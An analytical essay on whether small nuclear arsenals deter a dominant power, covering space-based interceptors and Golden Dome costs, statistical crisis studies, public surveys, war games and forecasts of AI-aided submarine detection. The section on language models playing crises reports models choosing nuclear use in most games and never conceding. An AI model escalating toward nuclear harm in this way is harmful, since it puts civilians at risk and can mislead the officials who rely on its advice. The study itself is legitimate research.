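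Israel's Iron Dome is said to stop 80 to 90 per cent of the short-range rockets it engages, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that this record doesn't carry over to intercontinental missiles. Letting 10 per cent through is tolerable when the rockets carry small conventional explosives, but a single nuclear warhead could destroy a city.

These defences look more useful against what remains after a first strike. China's long-range missiles can carry more than 400 warheads. An American strike would have to destroy over 97 per cent of them to leave only the 11 objects that today's interceptors can engage, and that assumes China uses no decoys. With several hundred more interceptors, the strike could destroy a much smaller share. For this reason, Wu warned in 2013 that large-scale, highly effective defences would give the United States a real first-strike capability,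 which it could use to coerce China.

### Interceptors in orbit

Shooting a missile down while its engines are still burning avoids the decoy problem, because the missile hasn't released any decoys yet. But the interceptor has to be close, and an orbiting interceptor spends most of its time over other parts of the world. Keeping one near North Korea at all times therefore requires a very large number in orbit.

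Press reports often say that stopping one modern missile would take about 1,600 space-based interceptors. The number comes from the American Physical Society's study group, which applied the method of the society's 2003 study to the Hwasong-18, a solid-fuelled North Korean missile whose engines burn for only about 170 seconds. The group assumed that sensors would need 30 seconds to detect the launch and 15 more to work out where the missile was going. The intercept must happen within 165 seconds of launch to be useful, so an interceptor fired as soon as the sensors finish has 120 seconds to reach the missile.

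The older, liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, which would give an interceptor about 220 seconds to reach it. In that time, an interceptor with a top speed of 4 kilometres a second could cover roughly twice the distance and therefore about four times the area, so a quarter as many interceptors are enough.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | If commanders have 30 seconds to decide |
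|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The figure of 1,600 is therefore for a system that fires almost automatically. It also assumes that every interceptor works, and it does not include defending Alaska or cities in the northern United States. A better choice of orbits, however, might cut the number by up to half.

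*There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) assumes 1,600 interceptors for each of about 750 Russian and Chinese missiles and arrives at a total of 1.2 million. That is probably much too high. Multiplying is correct for missiles that leave one small area within about 200 seconds of each other. After that, fresh interceptors have moved into place, and missiles launched from far-apart fields would come within reach of different interceptors.

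Physicists in an American Physical Society group found that interceptors based on land, at sea or on aircraft would have little or no ability to protect the whole continental United States from the Hwasong-18. According to the society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025), the group modelled fast interceptors launched from an altitude of 15 kilometres, with speeds of 4 and 5 kilometres a second. Many intercepts would also have to happen over China.

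The cost-exchange ratio strongly favours the weaker state. The group put the initial cost of 400 orbital interceptors at $8 billion to $13 billion, and the cost of a constellation to defend against one Hwasong-18 at about four times that. Based on American prices, one more missile might cost North Korea $20 million. The group concluded that the United States would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to match each added missile. Commercial rockets have made launches far cheaper and could cut the cost of such a system by a factor of ten or more, but the ratio would still be around 100 to 1.

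A second model gives similar results. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculated that constellations for a range of threats would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars upfront. They also think Russia and China could easily acquire effective countermeasures.

### Golden Dome

The United States is nevertheless trying to build orbital interceptors as part of Golden Dome, a missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. His order called for protection against every kind of missile attack, whether from Russia, China or a smaller state. The current plan is more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that its priority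 was "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". (Decapitation here means a surprise attack on the country's leaders.)

Guetlein wants to link existing sensors and interceptors well enough to handle those two threats by 2028. A second stage, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. The first stage matters more to North Korea than to China, because a system that could stop only a few missiles would barely affect China's arsenal of several hundred unless an American strike had already destroyed most of it.

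The cost estimates are for different systems. Guetlein estimated that his programme would cost $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would fully carry out Trump's order. Wilkins reports an estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The institute also considered a constellation of as many as 85,400 interceptors, which could cost up to $6 trillion by itself. Guetlein says outsiders misunderstand the design, but the budget office's head of national security analysis said in August that the Pentagon had refused the office's requests for briefings.

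The orbital interceptors are at an early stage. By August 2026, twelve contractors had passed a first round of ground tests, showing that they could send data from sensors to interceptors or fire a spacecraft's engines. Flight tests begin in 2027 and require the contractors to launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting an accelerating missile. The Space Force expects to pay $3.2 billion in prizes before it decides whether to order a full constellation.

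Golden Dome may run out of money first. Congress gave missile defence an extra $24 billion in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. By August 2026 the Pentagon had committed 90 per cent of Golden Dome's funding, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). Trump has asked for $18 billion more through a special budget bill, but Senate majority leader John Thune indicated in September that this money was unlikely to come. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) reports that the programme's head warned the effort would probably end if it did not get the extra money.

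Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the whole project in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, but they also led the American Physical Society's study, so their article doesn't independently confirm it. Stein and colleagues did their own modelling, so their agreement is stronger evidence. There is good evidence that Golden Dome won't protect the United States from a full Russian or Chinese attack in the near future. It is less clear whether it could stop two or three surviving North Korean missiles, which depends mostly on how good North Korea's decoys are.

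### What the models leave out

The examples above assume that the weaker state waits until the attack has landed before it retaliates. A state that launches on warning could have fired many of its silo missiles by then, which would make it much harder to disarm. After a week of conventional bombing, a state might have fewer weapons than the model assumes, and worse communications. An analyst can therefore find the same arsenal safe or helpless depending on which day of the crisis they assume the attack comes.

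The models also mostly leave out the decision to retaliate. They usually assume that a country will fire its surviving missiles, although leaders who still have cities to lose may hold back.

A state can also deliver a bomb without a long-range missile. The American Physical Society lists ways that Russia or China might go around American defences, including short-range missiles from ships near the coast, cruise missiles and underwater drones. A small state might manage a crude version of one of these, and an exchange model that counts only long-range missiles would leave it out.

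Most importantly, a model can't include the chance that it is wrong. Suppose planners tell a president that an attack has a 2 per cent chance of leaving any weapon able to strike back, but the president thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they have missed something big, such as an unknown tunnel or a second set of launchers. If such a mistake would make retaliation almost certain, the overall risk is about 12 per cent. Most of that risk comes from the possible mistake. Better missiles would not reduce that part, and the planners can't rehearse the whole attack to find out what they have missed.

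## Statistical studies of arsenal size and crises

Exchange models cannot show whether the weapons that might survive an attack would deter a government. Political scientists have studied this question using databases of past confrontations, checking whether states with more or better-protected warheads fared better than states with a few.

Many of the older datasets are too crude to show the effect of arsenal size because they record only whether a state has nuclear weapons. A country with one bomb and a superpower with 20,000 get the same entry. Researchers who use such data are assuming existential deterrence, so they cannot test it. Gartzke, Kaplow and Mehta (2014) noted in *The Determinants of Nuclear Force Structure* that researchers had written a great deal about why states build a first bomb but little about which weapons they add afterwards. They proposed a "portfolio" theory, in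 which states want several kinds of nuclear weapon system for deterrence.

That theory is about what governments build and doesn't address whether the weapons make them safer. It also points to a difficulty in comparing outcomes, since countries that can afford submarines and mobile missiles tend to be strong in other ways too.

### Do more warheads win crises?

The best-known evidence for larger arsenals comes from *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), by the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig. Like Schelling, he treats a nuclear crisis as a contest of risk-taking. The side that would lose less in a nuclear war can let the danger rise further, so its opponent gives way first.

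Kroenig tested whether countries with more warheads than their opponents were more likely to win crises. He studied 20 crises between 1946 and 2001, most of them involving the superpowers, from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, an academic database. These crises contained 26 pairs of opponents. He counted a country as winning if it achieved its goals, and counted compromise, stalemate and defeat as failure. The side with more warheads won more often, even after he allowed for conventional strength, the stakes and second-strike capability. He calculated that if arsenal size had no effect, chance alone would produce a link this strong only about 3 times in 1,000.

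Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reran Kroenig's analysis. His 52 entries were 26 pairs, each entered once from each side, and one side's victory usually means the other's failure. His statistical program should have grouped the entries by pair, but a coding error produced 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting the error and using a method suited to small samples raised the p-value from 0.003 to about 0.07. That is slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but it does not prove that extra warheads are useless. The size of the effect is even less certain. For some of the effects they estimated, the plausible range ran from almost nothing to an 80 per cent increase in the chance of victory.

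The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Kroenig included France in the Berlin crisis of 1961, when it had no usable nuclear weapons, and Israel in the war of June 1967, when the CIA believed it had none. He also counted a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as a crisis between Washington and Moscow, although the United States did little more than help Belgian troops get there. Higgins and colleagues proposed changes to these cases and several others. If each change had even a 5 per cent chance of being right, Kroenig's result was not statistically significant even at the more lenient 10 per cent level.

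In all but two of the entries, the side with nuclear superiority also had conventional superiority. The data can therefore hardly separate the effect of having more warheads from the effect of having a stronger army, navy and economy. Kroenig's result does not show whether a weak state would gain anything by building another hundred warheads while remaining weak in every other respect.

Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning crises and having an assured second strike, and it held in nearly every version of their analysis. If correct, this supports minimal deterrence, because a small force can be hard to destroy. But they called the finding tentative. Before 2001, the countries with such forces were mainly the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, and the last two were American allies. Some of the apparent benefit of second-strike submarines may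 come from being a superpower or being allied with one.

### When the gap is very wide

Kroenig's measure treats a lead of one warhead the same as a lead of ten thousand. In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin (2023) looked separately at lopsided crises, which are closer to the situation of a small nuclear state. They first counted any lead as lopsided, then raised the required ratio step by step, checking each time whether the stronger side still did better. Their data also came from the ICB project and ran to 2010.

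When they counted any lead as superiority, they found the same advantage that Kroenig had. The advantage disappeared once they required at least twice as many weapons, and at higher ratios the stronger side did worse. Sukin's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) reports that where one side had at least 18 times as many weapons, the weaker side deterred its adversary 82 per cent of the time. Where the ratio was 50 or more, the stronger side never achieved its goals, apart from one arguable exception involving France in 1961. According to the January 2026 estimates, the United States has about six times as many warheads as China and about sixty times as many as North Korea.

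Fanlo and Sukin's explanation of these numbers makes them much less reassuring about small arsenals than they appear. They argue that a vastly weaker state usually gives in before a quarrel becomes a crisis, because it knows a nuclear war could annihilate it. It stands firm only when giving in would also threaten its existence. The crises in the database are therefore the ones in which the weaker side was desperate enough to run enormous risks.

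Governments choose which confrontations to enter, and crisis databases omit the ones they avoid. Researchers call this a selection effect, and it can greatly distort estimates of how often weaker states succeed. Suppose a dominant power makes 100 demands on weaker nuclear states. In 90 cases the weaker state quietly complies, and no crisis occurs. In the other ten its survival is at stake, so it refuses, and it prevails in eight. A researcher who looks only at the ten crises will report that weaker states succeed 80 per cent of the time, but their success rate across all 100 demands is 8 per cent.

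The distortion matters less for minimal deterrence, because a small arsenal is mainly meant to prevent a disarming strike or an invasion, and both threaten the state's existence. The 82 per cent may be a fair guide to such cases if it is based on enough of them. If it came from nine crises out of eleven, for example, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 98 per cent.

The study's measure of survivability is also crude. Fanlo and Sukin counted a state as having a second-strike capability if it had submarine-launched missiles, mobile missiles or nuclear-armed aircraft continuously in the air. A state would therefore qualify even if it kept all its mobile missiles in garrison.

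### Who starts the crisis

Kyungwon Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, tried to avoid part of the selection problem by studying the earlier decision whether to start a crisis. Governments can see roughly how many weapons an opponent has before they decide. If numbers matter, they should matter most then, when a government can still stay out. Suh compiled new data on the strategic nuclear balance between nuclear-armed states and measured whether one of them started a crisis with another.

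He found that having the larger arsenal did not make a nuclear-armed opponent less likely to start a crisis, and the result held when he measured the balance in other ways. So governments did not clearly start crises with opponents that had smaller arsenals more often than with those that had larger ones. This finding is more relevant to a weak state than any count of crisis victories.

A finding of no effect is weak evidence when the event is rare, because a study could easily miss a moderate effect. A dominant power also has no need to start a crisis with a state that gives way in advance. Starting a crisis falls far short of launching a disarming strike, and a government might be willing to move troops against a state with twenty warheads, or send it an ultimatum, but still be unwilling to bomb the warheads.

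Robert Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) examines how lower-level fighting depends on whether nuclear weapons could survive a first strike. Trager argued that earlier work had compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones and overlooked differences among the nuclear states. In his model, conventional war is much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, because any clash could then become a nuclear war. His data on nuclear-armed states fit the model, with far more military disputes where both sides had a secure second-strike capability. That may partly reflect the American-Soviet rivalry, which combined secure arsenals with disputes all over the world.

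If Trager is right, a weak state that protects its missiles better may face more border clashes and limited strikes, because its adversary no longer fears that a small fight will turn nuclear. Leaving the missiles exposed would be a poor way to prevent such clashes, since exposed missiles deter them by creating a danger that one side will fire first.

### Threats to extract concessions

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied a different kind of event from Kroenig and reached a conclusion opposed to his. They examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force if it did not get one. Such threats are a different test from deterrence, because the target has to give something up, whereas a deterred state only has to leave things as they are.

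A threat counted as a success if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. *Standoffs*, a chapter of the book that Sechser and Fuhrmann published in 2017, reports these rates:

| Challenger | Threats that succeeded | Threats accompanied by a show of force |
|---|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons | 20% | 78% |
| Had none | 32% | 74% |
| Had them and faced a target without them | 16% | 75% |
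| All other challengers | 33% | 75% |

Only ten of the threats by nuclear-armed challengers succeeded. After controlling for conventional power, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated that nuclear weapons lowered a threat's chance of success from 41 to 29 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The right-hand column shows that challengers with a nuclear monopoly were no more willing than others to make a show of force, which fits poorly with Kroenig's theory that superiority works by making a state bolder.

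The 16 per cent also matters to a small nuclear state because countries with no nuclear weapons usually refused the demands of nuclear powers. In 1968, for example, North Korea refused a United States demand to return the captured ship *Pueblo*. So when a dominant power fails to get its way with a state that has a few dozen warheads, the warheads may have contributed little to the failure.

Sechser and Fuhrmann tested the usual rebuttal, that nuclear powers may save their threats for the hardest cases, in which any challenger would fail. They found that 51 per cent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues on which targets resist most, compared with 72 per cent of other challengers' demands. Their conclusion also held when they used a statistical model that estimates together whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat works.

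Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, still think that both camps have handled selection badly. When two governments can see a crisis coming, the one in the weaker position can avoid it. The pairs that go ahead are fairly evenly matched in commitment and capability, and the outcome depends on how they signal to each other during the crisis. Nuclear weapons could therefore have a large effect on which crises happen and still show no effect on who wins them. This is a serious objection to counting victories, whether or not the count favours superiority, but it applies less to Suh's study, which looks at whether crises start.

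### Successes that leave no record

No database can include an attack that an adversary considered and quietly decided against. These studies cover only crises, in which deterrence had already failed to prevent a confrontation. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue that a survivable force is enough and that superiority adds nothing. But they concede that confident claims about what nuclear weapons have prevented are speculative, and this applies to their own side too.

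Critics also object to treating crises as interchangeable data points, because so much depends on particular leaders and accidents. This objection is hard to answer statistically, since researchers can dispute even basic facts about a single crisis. For the 1969 crisis between China and the Soviet Union, one of the most relevant cases in the data, the ICB project recorded a stalemate. Kroenig changed this to a Soviet victory, relying on Henry Kissinger's memoirs. Higgins and colleagues changed it back, noting that Chinese troops remained on the disputed island. Sechser and Fuhrmann list two failed Soviet threats that year, one of which counts as a success under a looser definition because China agreed to talks after minor fighting.

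Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, are not surprised that researchers disagree. They argue that nuclear crises work in different ways, so results will depend on which cases researchers choose and how they code them. David Logan, in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, disputes two assumptions behind researchers' main measurement, that warhead counts describe the nuclear balance and that governments know what the balance is.

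None of these datasets extends to the Korean crisis of 2017. Even a perfect record of restraint would not rule out a substantial risk of attack. Suppose complete archives showed that dominant powers had seriously considered a disarming strike ten times and held back each time. If the chance of an attack had been one in four on each occasion, ten peaceful outcomes in a row would still happen about 6 per cent of the time.

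## Surveys and war games

There have been only a few nuclear crises, and nobody can rerun one with a different number of warheads. Researchers have therefore invented crises and recorded what members of the public, officials and, more recently, language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) choose to do. This lets them change one condition at a time, although the people making the choices have nothing to lose.

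### Targets that cannot reply

Most of the survey work concerns targets without nuclear weapons. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans how they would destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory in Syria. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was no more likely to succeed than a conventional one, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

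In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) surveyed Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. A majority put protecting American troops and achieving American war aims first, even if that meant killing millions of foreign civilians with nuclear weapons. An article in Lawfare reports experiments in the United States and India in which 37 to 54 per cent of people supported nuclear use, even by a foreign country.

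These results suggest that a weak state should not count on moral objections from the dominant power's public. They provide much less evidence about fear of retaliation. The Lawfare article points out that none of the targets had nuclear weapons, and Sagan told Washington Monthly that he would not apply the Iran findings directly to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

### A disarming strike on North Korea

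In February 2019 the polling firm YouGov presented a more relevant case to a representative sample of 3,000 Americans. Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019) wrote a fictional news story for the survey, which they report in *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea*. In the story, North Korea had resumed testing a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the continental United States, and the US government was considering a large airstrike to destroy North Korea's nuclear capabilities. Six randomly chosen groups read different versions, five of which concerned an unprovoked strike.

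| Type of strike | Chance of success | American cities at risk? | North Korean deaths | Share preferring the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 90% | No | 15,000 | Lower than 41%, but not significantly |
| Conventional | 90% | Yes, three | 15,000 | 41% |
| Conventional | 50% | Yes, three | 15,000 | 23% |
| Nuclear | 90% | Yes | 15,000 | 33% |
| Nuclear | 90% | Yes | 1.1 million | No significant change |

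Most people opposed the strike in each of the five versions. The sixth group read that North Korea had also attacked an American warship and killed 46 sailors, and 52 per cent of that group preferred a large conventional attack in reply.

Respondents reacted to the chance of success and hardly at all to the number of deaths. In the first version, North Korean retaliation would kill up to 13,500 Americans, so a 10 per cent chance of retaliation meant about 1,350 expected deaths. Adding 300,000 deaths in three American cities raised expected deaths more than twentyfold, to about 31,000, yet support did not fall. Cutting the chance of success from 90 to 50 per cent raised expected deaths only fivefold, to about 157,000, and support fell by almost half. In terms of the decision rule p × D > B, these respondents seem to have considered p, the chance of retaliation, and ignored D, the damage.

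The results have other explanations, however. A missile that can hit American cities makes attacking North Korea more dangerous, but it also makes North Korea look more dangerous if left alone. One respondent wrote that not striking meant a "100 percent chance of future attack". This sets q, the chance of being hit after waiting, at 1, which makes almost any strike look worthwhile. Lowering the chance of success makes retaliation more likely, but it also makes the strike less likely to achieve anything. Someone who did not care about retaliation might still reject an attack that would fail half the time.

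The story may have encouraged the belief that war was coming. 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) objected that it offered a false choice between attacking first and suffering an attack later, and did not mention diplomacy or the American forces that deter Kim. Yet 63 per cent of respondents said the threat of devastating retaliation could deter Kim from using nuclear weapons, so many of them evidently did not think an attack was inevitable. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2019), an American political blog, noted that the American strike would violate the UN Charter.

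Some Americans outside the experiment also favoured attacking a country they thought could hit back. In a CNN poll of August 2017, 50 per cent supported military action over North Korea's long-range weapons and 77 per cent believed it could already hit the United States, so at least 27 per cent held both views. Many people may expect a strike to destroy every weapon. When Haworth and colleagues gave respondents no odds, a third put the chance of destroying all of North Korea's nuclear weapons at 75 per cent or more. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, had said there was no conceivable way to do this from the air, because nobody could know where all the weapons were.

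Public opinion would probably restrain a president less than the preference figures suggest. Only 33 per cent preferred the nuclear strike that would kill 15,000 North Koreans, but 50 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered it. Opinions also differed greatly by party loyalty. Even when an attack had a 50 per cent chance of success, 44 per cent of Trump supporters preferred it, compared with 8 per cent of everyone else. These answers may also be unstable. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes later work by Sagan and Valentino, which found that Americans' attitudes shift with the arguments they read in press reports.

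For minimal deterrence, the survey's main gap is that in its scenario a strike either removed North Korea's ability to retaliate or left three American cities in danger. The survey did not compare one surviving warhead with ten, so it can't show whether more surviving warheads would have reduced support for a strike. It also does not refute Bundy's claim about a single city, because he was describing leaders who would have to live with the decision, and these respondents were filling in an online questionnaire.

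### Officials in a losing war

War games can put people with relevant experience in the leaders' place. *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (Garlauskas, Park and Imai, 2026) describes Guardian Tiger III, a three-day tabletop exercise (a war game played by discussion). The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran it, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored it. The more than 100 participants, mostly officials and military officers, came from the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Britain, France and Sweden. Current and former American government experts played North Korea, China and Russia.

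The scenario is set in 2032. North Korea has attacked some South Korean islands, the fighting has grown beyond what it intended, and it does not appear to be winning. Its long-range missiles give it a credible second strike against the continental United States. The exercise had four turns, and North Korea launched a nuclear attack in each.

| Turn | North Korean nuclear attack | Response by the United States and South Korea |
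|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nuclear torpedo sinks a South Korean warship | Destroy the Kim family's villas at Wonsan |
| 2 | A thermonuclear warhead explodes above the islets of Dokdo | Continue counterstrikes; send nuclear-capable aircraft, without warheads, to Kunsan air base |
| 3 | A 1.5-kiloton warhead puts Osan air base out of action | Limited conventional and nuclear strikes, with an ultimatum |
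| 4 | Several short-range missiles destroy the aircraft at Kunsan | Conventional and nuclear strikes on North Korea's nuclear forces and command, to end the regime |

The last response set off retaliation under orders North Korea had issued in advance, as its 2022 law provides. The exercise stopped there, and the organisers did not estimate the damage.

The players attempted a disarming strike on a state that could probably still hit American cities, which counts against the view that such a strike is unthinkable once a weak state has a credible second strike. But they did so only after four nuclear attacks. Even after the strike on Osan, when declared American policy called for ending the regime, they debated at length and then offered terms that could have left Kim in power, perhaps partly because they feared his remaining weapons. Each new attack would have made waiting look more dangerous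 and the players harder to deter. A weak state that uses a few warheads to save itself from defeat may therefore lose the protection of the rest.

Garlauskas and colleagues infer that a nuclear-armed adversary losing a war with the United States is more likely to launch a limited nuclear attack than to accept defeat. They want the United States and its allies to be ready to keep fighting after such an attack, partly because they think this readiness would help deter it. The exercise is weak evidence that a losing adversary would choose a nuclear attack over defeat, since its designers built the scenario so that North Korea had plausible reasons for a nuclear attack at the start of every turn. They acknowledge that the exercise was "not truly free play". Several of their recommendations would also give work to the agency that sponsored the study.

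The misunderstandings between the teams are more informative because they do not seem to have been scripted. The American and South Korean players meant the bombing of the villas as a measured, non-nuclear reply and made clear that they were not trying to kill Kim, but the North Korean team found it more escalatory than a nuclear strike on a ship or port would have been. A dominant power could evidently provoke nuclear retaliation with an attack it considers restrained. The players were also so absorbed in answering each attack that they had little time to prepare for the next.

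A single exercise cannot show how often such a war would end in a disarming strike, because a different group might have accepted a ceasefire in turn three. The organisers also did not repeat it with a smaller or more vulnerable North Korean arsenal, as a test of minimal deterrence would have required.

### Crises played by language models

Language models can play the same crisis many times at little cost. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three of them play rival national leaders: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. One state had 1,944 warheads, and the other had 347 but a stronger army. Each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

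At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats against cities. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's random accidents raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum.

In Payne's war games, nuclear threats seldom produced restraint. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as attacks. After nuclear use, the figure was 18 per cent by one count and 14 per cent by another. Of 285 explicit "if you do this, we will do that" threats, 27 per cent led the opponent to step down on the next turn. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing.

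The rules explain a good deal of these results, which on their face are bad news for deterrence. Models won by gaining territory, and the side that escalated further in a turn gained more of it. Threats against cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear attacks weakened both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not count civilian deaths, so the score left out almost all of the damage D. Some scenarios also strongly encouraged attack. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that hesitation meant annihilation.

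The game also did not really test a small arsenal, because the weaker state had 347 warheads, more than France has now. The stronger state had almost six times as many, but in a sample of the status display that the models saw each turn, it held only 57 per cent of total nuclear power. Several models wrote of "parity". The results are more relevant to two fairly equal powers than to the United States and North Korea.

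RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by the analyst Leo Keay, argues that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into how a real crisis would escalate. Keay gave an AI model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games, then ran hundreds of simulations of American nuclear strategy, including a war with China over Taiwan in 2030. A side tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the regional conventional war, well before its survival was in doubt. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with people, but this agreement is weaker evidence because the model had been given lessons from earlier war games. If the pattern is right, though, winning a regional war could put a weaker nuclear state in danger, because the dominant power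 might use nuclear weapons just to avoid defeat.

Leaders who consult such systems have more reason to worry about inconsistency than about a general bias towards war. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not account for the whole change, but a model that seemed cautious in peacetime tests could give very different advice in a crisis with an ultimatum. The choice of model also mattered. In the same scenario about keeping allies loyal, Claude and Gemini escalated quickly to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between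 the United States and China.

None of this shows what a president would do with a model's advice. Payne's models were playing to win a game, which is a different task from listing the risks of a disarming strike for an official. The three models are also out of date, and 21 games are too few to establish how even those three behave.

Simulations could still help answer the question that the surveys and Guardian Tiger III left open. Payne kept the two arsenals the same size in every game. Researchers could instead run the same crisis hundreds of times with one, five, 20 or 50 warheads expected to survive, and with a heavy penalty for each city lost. This would show whether how often a model attacks falls steadily as the number of warheads rises or drops sharply after the first. Researchers would then have to put the same choices to experienced officials to find out whether people respond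 the same way.

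## Forecasts of how advanced AI would affect finding and intercepting weapons

The surveys and war games took the odds of a successful disarming strike as given. Advanced AI could raise those odds by helping a dominant power find and destroy more of the weaker state's hidden weapons and shoot down more of the warheads that survive.

Forecasters disagree about how much difference advanced AI would make. Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026) that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, were much more doubtful in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare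 since 1985, gives the most detailed forecast for submarines in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025).

### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

Better software can pick fainter sounds out of the noise, but only up to a point. Submarines are rare and noise is everywhere, so a detector sensitive enough to catch a very quiet submarine will also raise many false alarms. Stefanick found that published detectors based on neural networks still did worse as the signal got weaker relative to the noise.

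He also calculated how long ten American attack submarines would take to find five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. He assumed that the searchers know which fifth of the area each target is in, detect anything within 10 kilometres, and never have a false alarm. Two searchers travelling at 10 kilometres an hour together sweep 400 square kilometres an hour, so they need 63 days to cover the 600,000 square kilometres where one target could be. If the targets keep moving, they can move into water that has already been searched, and the searchers need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after about 180.

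These assumptions favor the searcher, yet the search is far too slow for a surprise attack. Getting the same result in one day would take about 1,800 searchers, and the US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022. Underwater drones could make up the shortfall, but they carry smaller sensors. If each had a tenth of the detection range and half the speed, the one-day search would need 36,000 of them.

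An attacker could instead use drones to follow submarines from the moment they leave port. Each drone would eventually run out of power, so another would have to be close enough to take over wherever the submarine went. Stefanick assumes the drones could signal each other over 10 kilometres, which means one drone for every 100 square kilometres. Covering the American patrol areas, about 10 million square kilometres, would take 100,000 drones on station and many more in transit or under repair. He thinks this is impractical, and that a signal loud enough to carry 10 kilometres would probably reveal the drones.

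Pimpale thinks AI could help most by combining data from several imperfect sensors. Radar satellites may detect the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Laser satellites can detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, but not through cloud or ice. Magnetic sensors work only at close range, because doubling the distance cuts the signal to an eighth. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale agrees that none of these sensors is decisive alone. He estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could build a working combination of them in two to four years.

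Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites could reliably track a submarine moving slowly at depth. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years. Eli Sanchez is about as confident in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026). He examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) improves detection, and only gradually. David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, thinks the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. Stefanick's forecast is easier to check than Stupples's because Stefanick published his calculations.

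Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States could often track Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and at first had to pass through a narrow stretch of the North Atlantic lined with American listening devices. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled that his staff could "do a body count" of them. In 2018, a retired naval intelligence officer told Congress that the navy could not count on finding China's submarines once a crisis began. Submarines may therefore be exposed for years and then become safe again, and their owner may not know at the time.

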